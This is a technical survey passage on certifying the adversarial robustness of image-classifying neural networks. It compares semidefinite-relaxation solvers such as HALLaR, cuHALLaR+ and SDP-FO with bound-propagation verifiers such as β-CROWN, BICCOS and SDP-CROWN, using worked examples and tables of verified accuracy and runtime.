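Monteiro and colleagues' HALLaR combines several of these ideas. It stores X as UUᵀ and uses the augmented Lagrangian outer loop above. For each set of multipliers, it improves U with an accelerated gradient method, then computes the eigenvector of the gradient matrix with the smallest eigenvalue. If this shows that U is not close to optimal, HALLaR adds the eigenvector to U as a new column, much as Chiu and Zhang do. Unlike knitro, it needs only products with the problem data and never factors a large matrix.

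HALLaR assumes a known limit on the trace of X, scaled to 1. At the end of each round, it sets θ = max(−λ_min, 0) and adds θI to the slack matrix, which makes the dual solution feasible. This is the same eigenvalue repair as before, so each round yields a valid bound if λ_min is exact. On a laptop, HALLaR solved a graph problem with about 4 million rows and 40 million constraints to a relative precision of 10⁻⁵ in 2.5 hours.

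LoRADS starts with X = UUᵀ, then switches to X = UVᵀ, penalises the difference between U and V, and improves each in turn while holding the other fixed. It adds columns using a heuristic instead of an eigenvector test. Han and colleagues adapted it for GPUs in 2024 as cuLoRADS. Aguirre, Cifuentes and colleagues (2025) did the same for HALLaR with *cuHALLaR*, which they report was 2 to 25 times faster than cuLoRADS on many large problems. It took 142 seconds to solve a matrix completion problem (filling in the missing entries of a table) with 8 million rows and about 300 million constraints.

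The newest version removes the need for a trace limit. Aguirre, Monteiro and Sujanani (2026), in *A Low-Rank Augmented Lagrangian Frank-Wolfe-Based Method*, explain that a limit set too low can exclude every optimal solution, and one set too high can slow the solver. Their cuHALLaR+ doubles the penalty β each round and lets each Frank-Wolfe step change the overall size of X. On a matrix completion problem with 2 million rows, it took 31 seconds on one H200 graphics card, compared with about 4,100 seconds for cuLoRADS.

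Results on a broader set of problems are more relevant to verification than results on huge graph and completion problems, which have sparse constraints and solutions of very low rank. On 81 relaxations of the quadratic assignment problem, which assigns facilities to locations, cuHALLaR+ solved 80 to a relative precision of 10⁻⁴. The interior-point solver CSDP solved 56, HALLaR 17 and cuLoRADS 1. On a standard mixed benchmark with a one-hour limit, cuHALLaR+ solved 27 problems, cuLoRADS 15 and CARDAL, another GPU solver, 14. The rank was 2 on one family of graphs but 465 on the largest random assignment problem.

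A verification problem with 10,000 activations is tiny next to the largest of these examples, and the constraint products are just batches of network passes, one for each column of U. Two things would need work:

- These solvers expect equality constraints. Turning each inequality into an equality adds a slack variable, which can raise the number of rows from 10,000 to about 40,000. The factor still fits easily in memory, but the trace limit must cover the slack variables as well.
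- Nobody knows the rank of the solution for a large convolutional network. Ten columns were enough for Chiu and Zhang's small networks. The general theory guarantees only that some solution has rank at most √(2m), or about 280 for 40,000 constraints.

cuHALLaR+ also accepts a slightly negative λ_min when it stops, so its multipliers need the eigenvalue repair before they prove anything. For this final step the trace limit is available after all, because the activation limits imply one.

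### Choosing a solver

| Solver | Main storage | Accuracy reached | Valid dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM-Full | U and a sparse linear system | Duality gap of 10⁻⁸ on small networks | After the repair |
| SCS | P | Modest | After the repair |
| SDPNAL+ | P | Higher than SCS | After the repair |
| Spectral bundle | k eigenvectors | Moderate | At every evaluation |
| SketchyCGAL | Multipliers and a sketch | Often low | After the repair |
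| HALLaR, cuHALLaR | U | 10⁻⁵ | Every round |
| cuHALLaR+ | U | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ | After the repair |
| LoRADS, cuLoRADS | U and V | 10⁻⁵ on some problems | After the repair |

BM-Full is the best choice in this group for a ball-shaped region and a network with at most about 1,000 activations. It takes a few minutes per image, and its bound is close to the PGD bound. For a box-shaped region and a network of that size, it is rarely worth the extra time over α,β-CROWN.

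SDP-FO is the only solver discussed so far with published semidefinite certificates for ordinary convolutional networks with 10,000 activations, so it remains the default for anyone who needs such certificates now. A spectral bundle method is probably the best starting point for a faster alternative, since it can reuse SDP-FO's Lagrangian and matrix products unchanged. cuHALLaR+ could bring a larger speedup but requires the reformulation with slack variables. MLP-Adv is a sensible first test for either, because MOSEK can compute the exact optimum there and SDP-FO's average gap of 0.10 provides a baseline.

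## Bound propagation as a faster rival

In 2020, semidefinite relaxations were almost the only way to certify adversarially trained convolutional networks. According to the *β-CROWN* code repository, this was true of seven of the SDP-FO classifiers, all trained against PGD attacks and without a certificate. Within a year, a verifier using only linear bounds certified more images on the same seven networks, in under a minute per image. SDP-FO has been behind on box-shaped regions ever since. The semidefinite relaxation is still useful for balls, mainly as a source of better linear bounds.

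### Splitting ReLUs instead of tightening the relaxation

CROWN starts from φ and works backwards to the input. At each ReLU that can switch, it replaces the output with a linear function of the ReLU's input, chosen so that the expression can only rise. The result is a linear function of the network's input that is never below φ and whose maximum over a box or a ball has a simple formula. Some of the replacement lines may have any slope α between 0 and 1, and α-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient steps. If the maximum is still positive, a branching verifier splits on one ReLU that can switch, making one case with it on and one with it off. That ReLU is linear in each case, so its relaxation is exact. The verifier bounds both cases, splits any case whose bound is positive, and has proved the property when every remaining case has a bound at or below zero. A graphics card can process large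 batches of cases at once.

The small network from the 2018 paper shows how much this can gain. Its inputs lie between −ε and ε, its neurons are z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and φ = z₁ + z₂. The true maximum is 2ε, the LP bound is 3ε and the SDP bound is 2.41ε. Two splits give three cases:

- z₁ off: the triangle for z₂ gives φ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + ε, which is at most 2ε.
- z₁ on, z₂ off: φ = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2ε.
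- Both on: φ = 2x₁, which is at most 2ε.

So branching with the looser relaxation finds the exact answer, while the SDP alone does not. But each further split can double the number of cases, so the search runs out of time when too many ReLUs can switch.

Each split also restricts the input. In the first case, for example, x₁ + x₂ cannot be positive. CROWN could not use this restriction, so earlier verifiers needed a slow LP solver for it. *Beta-CROWN* gives each split constraint a multiplier β ≥ 0 and adds it to the expression during the backward pass. By weak duality, any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, and with fixed activation limits, the best α and β give the same bound as the LP for that case. Both β-CROWN and SDP-FO are first-order dual methods, but SDP-FO takes thousands of steps on one tight relaxation, while β-CROWN takes a few steps on each of many loose ones.

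### Results on the SDP-FO networks

Three later methods extend β-CROWN. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, and *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduced BICCOS. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues introduced the third in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) and reran the two older methods and plain β-CROWN for comparison. The table gives verified accuracy in percent and the mean time per image, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The Clip-and-Verify column shows results for that method combined with BICCOS.

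| Network | PGD bound | SDP-FO | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 76.5 | 43.4 (over 20 h) | 71.0 (4.3 s) | 71.5 (6.6 s) | 76.0 (6.9 s) | 76.0 (6.4 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 50.0 | 39.6 (over 25 h) | 45.5 (5.3 s) | 48.5 (4.8 s) | 48.5 (3.9 s) | 48.5 (3.1 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 49.5 | 40.0 (over 25 h) | 46.5 (1.3 s) | 48.5 (2.6 s) | 48.5 (1.6 s) | 48.5 (1.3 s) |
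| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 53.0 | 39.6 (over 25 h) | 42.0 (4.0 s) | 47.5 (10.5 s) | 48.0 (9.0 s) | 48.0 (7.5 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 57.5 | 47.8 (over 25 h) | 51.0 (1.1 s) | 55.0 (5.9 s) | 56.0 (9.2 s) | 56.5 (5.1 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 65.0 | 32.8 (over 25 h) | 47.0 (8.3 s) | 49.5 (12.2 s) | 51.0 (10.8 s) | 51.5 (7.7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 63.5 | 46.0 (over 25 h) | 55.0 (2.9 s) | 58.5 (7.0 s) | 59.5 (4.7 s) | 60.5 (5.6 s) |

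BICCOS verified between 8 and 33 points more than SDP-FO. Nobody reran SDP-FO for these comparisons because it would have taken too long, so its figures come from the 2020 paper, which used 500 images, while the other columns use 200. The two samples seem about equally hard, since the PGD bounds for the four CIFAR-10 networks in the main 2020 table differ by at most two points between the samples. The SDP-FO figure for CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv probably contains a copying error.

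The times are harder to compare, for three reasons:

- The SDP-FO hours are estimates based on the longest runs. Many runs stopped earlier.
- SDP-FO ran on a P100, and a newer card might make it several times faster.
- The times from Zhou and colleagues cover only the images that each method verified. They leave out the images on which it ran out of time, which are the slowest.

The last point makes a large difference. In the 2021 experiments, β-CROWN verified 41.5% of images on CNN-A-Mix and averaged 49.6 seconds over all attempted images. In the 2025 rerun, it verified 42.0% and averaged 4.0 seconds over only the images it verified. The conclusion still holds, because GCP-CROWN had a limit of 200 seconds per image in its 2022 test, so even an image that timed out took less than 1/450 of the 25 hours.

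Most of the gain in accuracy comes from branching. On the MNIST network, CROWN without branching verified 1% of images in a tenth of a second each, while β-CROWN, with branching, verified 70.5% in 2021. On CNN-A-Mix, however, β-CROWN's 2021 lead over SDP-FO was only two points, which is within the sampling error. The lead became convincing only after GCP-CROWN added cutting planes.

### Why the later versions do better

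A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that removes impossible combinations of values from the relaxation. GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from CPLEX, a commercial solver for problems with whole-number variables. Each ReLU that can switch has a variable that equals 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off, and the relaxation also allows every value in between. CPLEX runs on the CPU with its own branching turned off and only generates cuts, while the GPU continues the search. When new cuts arrive, the verifier gives each one a multiplier and includes it in the backward pass.

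On a small CIFAR-10 network from a 2020 verification competition, this reduced the average number of cases from about 208,000 to 2,600 and the average time from 118 seconds to 4. It also eliminated timeouts, whereas β-CROWN had reached the one-hour limit on 3% of problems. However, CPLEX becomes too slow for the largest competition networks, which have 14 to 32 million weights.

BICCOS avoids CPLEX by learning from cases that the search has already closed. Suppose the verifier has proved the case with neuron 1 on and neuron 3 off. No counterexample can then have s₁ = 1 and s₃ = 0, so every counterexample satisfies s₁ ≤ s₃. In general, a closed case gives the cut

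(sum of s over the neurons that were on) − (sum of s over the neurons that were off) ≤ (number that were on) − 1.

This cut doesn't help the rest of the same search, because every other case already reverses at least one of the choices. BICCOS therefore drops the choices that contributed least to the bound and tries to prove the larger case that remains. If the proof still works when the only choice left is that neuron 1 is on, the cut becomes s₁ = 0, which helps wherever the search has not yet split neuron 1. BICCOS also starts several searches that split different neurons and shares the cuts among them.

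Clip-and-Verify improves the activation limits, which were also a major source of looseness in SDP-FO. β-CROWN could recompute them for every case, but this is too slow in practice, taking about 10 seconds per case for a network with the layer sizes of CNN-A. Zhou and colleagues reduced this to 0.3 seconds by reusing linear functions that CROWN had already computed. These functions turn each split into a linear constraint on the network's input, and the verifier can use the constraint in two ways.

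If two inputs lie between −1 and 1 and a split implies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, both inputs must be at least 0, so the box shrinks to a quarter of its area. The lower limit of a neuron that computes x₁ + 2x₂ then rises from −3 to 0. Zhou and colleagues call shrinking the box in this way relaxed clipping. Their complete clipping uses the constraint itself when it bounds the neuron and finds the exact limit, 1. With a single constraint, the algorithm finds the best value of one multiplier by sorting the points where the dual function changes slope. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

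On the SDP-FO networks, adding clipping to BICCOS raised its accuracy by at most one point, though it reduced the average time on six of the seven networks. BICCOS had already closed most of the gap to the PGD bound. On MNIST, one image in 200 remains undecided. CNN-B-Adv is again the exception, with 27 undecided images.

A branching proof needs no eigenvalue check, which removes one source of error, but it needs a valid bound for every case in the search. It also lacks the protection against rounding errors that a large relaxation gap gives.

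### A semidefinite bound for one layer

Ball-shaped regions are much harder for these verifiers. CROWN can maximise a linear function over a ball exactly, but it chooses its replacement lines to be valid on the box around the ball. In 2025, Chiu and colleagues introduced SDP-CROWN, which finds lines that need to be valid only on the ball. Their paper bounds the margin −φ from below, and the formulas here use the same sign.

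At a layer of n ReLUs, the backward pass has reached the expression cᵀReLU(x), where x holds the inputs to the ReLUs and c holds known coefficients. It needs a slope g and an offset h with

cᵀReLU(x) ≥ gᵀx + h for every x in the ball,

where the ball has centre x̂ and radius ρ. Suppose that α-CROWN has already supplied g. The aim is to find the largest valid h, which is the minimum of cᵀReLU(x) − gᵀx over the ball.

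The first step is to split x into its positive and negative parts, x = u − v, with u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 and uᵢvᵢ = 0. Then ReLU(x) = u, and the ball becomes

‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u − v)ᵀx̂ ≤ ρ² − ‖x̂‖².

In the semidefinite relaxation, each neuron has its own 3×3 matrix for the products of 1, uᵢ and vᵢ, with the entry for uᵢvᵢ fixed at zero. Only the ball constraint links different neurons. Let λ be its multiplier, let sᵢ and tᵢ be the multipliers for uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0, and define

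aᵢ = cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ and bᵢ = gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ.

The dual has one more variable μᵢ per neuron, and its matrix conditions involve only 2×2 matrices. Such a matrix is positive semidefinite when its diagonal entries and its determinant are non-negative. The dual is therefore to maximise

−½[λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + Σμᵢ]

subject to λμᵢ ≥ (aᵢ − sᵢ)² and λμᵢ ≥ (bᵢ − tᵢ)², with no variable below zero.

The solution can now be read off. Each μᵢ should be as small as possible. If aᵢ is positive, setting sᵢ = aᵢ reduces the first square to zero. Otherwise the best choice is sᵢ = 0. The same holds for bᵢ and tᵢ. So μᵢ = qᵢ²/λ, where qᵢ = min(aᵢ, bᵢ, 0), and the offset is

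h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖q‖²/λ].

Every λ > 0 gives a valid offset, so a solver can tune λ by gradient steps along with the slopes α, and the rest of the backward pass can stay the same. This adds one variable to the optimisation for a layer of n neurons, whereas a full semidefinite relaxation adds about n².

When the ball is centred at zero, q does not depend on λ. The best λ is ‖q‖/ρ, and the offset simplifies to h = −ρ‖q‖.

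Chiu and colleagues illustrate this with −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the unit disc, so c = (−1, −1). On the surrounding square, the triangle gives ReLU(x) ≤ ½x + ½ for each neuron. α-CROWN therefore has g = (−½, −½) and h = −1. With the same slope, both entries of q are −½, so the new offset is

h = −√(¼ + ¼) = −0.707.

In the example, ReLU(x) − ½x = ½|x|, so the best offset is the minimum of −½(|x₁| + |x₂|). This is −1 on the square, reached at a corner, and −0.707 on the disc. Adding the minimum of the linear part raises the full bound from −1.707 on the square to −1.414 on the disc, which is the exact minimum. For n neurons, the same calculation gives an offset of −n/2 on the box and −√n/2 on the ball. This is an improvement by a factor of √n, which Chiu and colleagues prove is the largest possible for a ball centred at zero.

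### Networks trained to have small norms

In a deep network, SDP-CROWN also needs a ball containing each hidden layer's activations. It can get one by multiplying the previous radius by the layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a vector. If the norms are large, the balls soon become too big to be useful.

Chiu and colleagues therefore retrained every network in their 2025 experiments to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. This training makes verification easier, so the networks are not verification-agnostic.

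Their largest network, ConvLarge for CIFAR-10, has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million weights. At a radius of 8/255, with times from a single V100 graphics card, the results were:

| Method | Verified | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| PGD bound | 72.5% | |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |
| Product of spectral norms | 47.5% | 1.2 s |
| BICCOS | 6% | 282 s |
| β-CROWN | 5% | 289 s |
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s |

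SDP-CROWN makes a nearly useless method work well here, on a network with three times as many neurons as the largest one SDP-FO verified. But the training also contributed a lot, as the third row shows. Multiplying the layers' norms together and comparing the product with the network's margin takes about a second, and this check alone verified three quarters as many images as SDP-CROWN.

SDP-CROWN also does not match a full semidefinite relaxation. On the smallest network in the study, it verified 32.5% of images, compared with 53% for BM-Full.

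### Keeping the shape of the region

A layer's weights turn a ball into an ellipsoid that is usually tilted and may be very narrow in some directions. The original SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in a larger one aligned with the axes, which loses the narrowness. In 2026, Chiu and colleagues published a version that keeps the exact relation z = Wx + b between the layer's inputs x and its ReLU inputs z. They call the resulting set an affine image and the method affine-image SDP-CROWN.

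The idea is easiest to follow with b = 0 and a region for x that is centred at zero. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the region's half-widths, so that the region is ‖D⁻¹x‖² ≤ 1. Write ReLU(z) = ½(z + r), where r stands for |z| and satisfies r² ≤ z². Each neuron now has its own multiplier λⱼ for this inequality, and the region has a multiplier σ. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of the λⱼ. With a factor of ½ on each multiplier, the part of the Lagrangian that is quadratic in x is

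½σ‖D⁻¹x‖² − ½xᵀWᵀΛWx.

If this is negative for some x, multiplying x by a large number makes the Lagrangian as low as we like, and the bound is useless. The relaxation therefore requires

σI ⪰ DWᵀΛWD.

The offset is then

h = −½[σ + Σ qⱼ²/λⱼ], with qⱼ = min(cⱼ − gⱼ, gⱼ, 0).

A good offset needs a small σ and large λⱼ, but for given λⱼ, the matrix condition requires σ to be at least the largest eigenvalue of M = DWᵀΛWD. The solver would therefore have to recompute this eigenvalue at every step, which is the same difficulty as in SDP-FO but on a smaller matrix.

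The original SDP-CROWN replaces the condition with a stricter one,

σ ≥ ‖WD‖² · max λⱼ,

where ‖WD‖ is the spectral norm. The norm doesn't depend on the multipliers, so the solver can compute it in advance. But the condition takes no account of which neurons overlap, and only the largest λⱼ counts, so there is no reason to choose different values for different neurons.

The new version uses scaled diagonal dominance. It chooses a positive number lᵢ for each input of the layer and sets

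σ = the largest, over all rows i, of Σⱼ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|.

Multiplying column j by lⱼ and dividing row i by lᵢ leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so by Gershgorin's theorem every choice of positive lᵢ gives a bound that is never too small, apart from rounding error. Gradient steps can tune the lᵢ together with the λⱼ. The calculation uses only sums, ratios and a maximum, without computing any eigenvalues.

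Row sums were usually too loose as a final check on SDP-FO. They work better here because the solver optimises a bound that includes them, so it can find multipliers that keep them small.

A layer of ten neurons shows the difference between the two substitutes. Let neurons 1 and 2 both read input x₁, let the other eight read one input each, and let the nine inputs lie in the unit ball. Take cⱼ = −1 and gⱼ = −½ for every neuron. The best offset is the minimum of −½Σ|zⱼ|, and the methods give:

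| Constraint used | Offset |
|---|---|
| Box around the region | −5 |
| Spectral norm | −2.24 |
| Row sums | −1.73 |
| Exact minimum | −1.73 |

The shared input makes the squared spectral norm 2 instead of 1, and the norm-based condition applies this factor to all ten neurons. But M is diagonal, with λ₁ + λ₂ in one entry and a single λⱼ in each of the others. The row-sum condition is therefore stricter only for the overlapping pair, and the solver can satisfy it by halving λ₁ and λ₂.

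In a convolutional layer, most entries of M are usually zero, because two inputs have a non-zero entry only if some filter window covers both. The first layer of CNN-A has 3,072 inputs and uses windows of 4×4 pixels. Each input can share a window only with inputs in the surrounding 7×7 area, across three colour channels, so each row of M has at most 147 non-zero entries. The software computes only those entries.

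The 2026 version also tunes the slope g freely instead of taking it from α-CROWN. The best slope on a box may be poor on a narrow ellipsoid, where no offset can make up for it. In tests on 20 images, tuning g freely tightened the original method's bounds on networks with large Lipschitz constants. Adding the affine image tightened them further, and tuning the lᵢ gave the best bounds.

### Results without special training

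Chiu and colleagues tested the new method on five networks that were not trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. One is CNN-A-Adv, from the SDP-FO experiments. The product of its spectral norms is 632, compared with 0.99 for the retrained network of the same architecture. The two NOR networks were trained normally, without attacks. The table gives the verified accuracy in percent and the mean time on a machine with RTX 4090 graphics cards. Methods with branching were limited to 150 seconds per instance.

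| Network and radius | PGD bound | Affine image with branching | Affine image | Original SDP-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5 | 49 (49 s) | 39.5 (25 s) | 9 (8 s) | 13.5 (123 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 53 | 42 (43 s) | 37.5 (21 s) | 14.5 (7 s) | 13.5 (116 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 75.5 | 61.5 (40 s) | 51.5 (21 s) | 34.5 (7 s) | 25 (104 s) |
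| MNIST, CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 98 | 86.5 (27 s) | 69 (10 s) | 42 (8 s) | 30.5 (112 s) |
| MNIST, CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 98.5 | 96.5 (7 s) | 90.5 (4 s) | 33 (8 s) | 3.5 (147 s) |

On CNN-A-Adv, the affine image alone verified about three times as many images as BICCOS in a fifth of the time. Branching raised the share of images verified by another 9.5 points. To keep the search fast, the verifier computes the affine-image multipliers once, before the first split, and reuses them in every case the splits create. Each new case starts with its parent's values for the other multipliers.

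These percentages can't be compared with the earlier ones for the same network, because neither perturbation region contains the other. The corners of the box with ε = 2/255 lie 111/255 from the centre, well outside a ball of radius 32/255, but the ball lets a single pixel value change by up to 32/255.

The results on the two NOR networks are perhaps the most encouraging, because their training is the most typical, but both networks are small, with two convolutional layers followed by a layer of about 100 neurons. In all five tests, the verifier kept the exact shape of the region only at the first layer and used looser constraints at later layers. The advantage may therefore be smaller in deeper networks, where later layers contribute more of the error. The implementation supports only ReLU networks.

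On the retrained networks, where the original method already worked well, the gains were smaller but the new method was often faster. It verified 66.5% of images on ConvLarge in 8 seconds each, and with branching it verified 70.5% in 14 seconds each. The original method took 39 seconds on this machine, about half as long as on the V100.

### Where a dual SDP solver still has a use

For a classifier and a box-shaped region, α,β-CROWN is a sensible verifier to try first. It includes β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and clipping. Running SDP-FO on the images it leaves undecided is rarely worthwhile. On CNN-B-Adv, α,β-CROWN leaves 27 images undecided, and running SDP-FO on them could take up to 729 hours, about a month, on a P100. SDP-FO also verified far fewer images than the branching methods on that network.

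The case for SDP-FO is stronger when φ is quadratic. The comparisons above cover only classifiers, whereas SDP-FO has also verified a limit on the squared error of an image-generating network. A bound-propagation tool could treat the squares as one more layer, and α,β-CROWN already handles functions other than ReLU. In the clipping experiments, it verified 61% of the test problems on a small vision transformer, which includes products and exponentials. But its linear bounds would treat each square separately, so a user with a quadratic specification should try both methods on a few examples.

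Small networks with ordinary training are another possible use, since BM-Full's semidefinite bounds did better than α,β-CROWN on one of them.

Balls are also the least explored case for SDP-FO. It needs only one extra multiplier to handle them, but the 2026 comparison does not include it, and a tighter method could narrow the 14.5-point gap on CNN-A-Adv. SDP-FO links the neurons of all neighbouring layers, while affine-image SDP-CROWN did so only at the first layer. A good experiment would run SDP-FO on that network's undecided images, using activation limits from affine-image SDP-CROWN. With 10,000 activations and up to 27 hours per image, a first test on ten images would take at most about eleven days on one P100.
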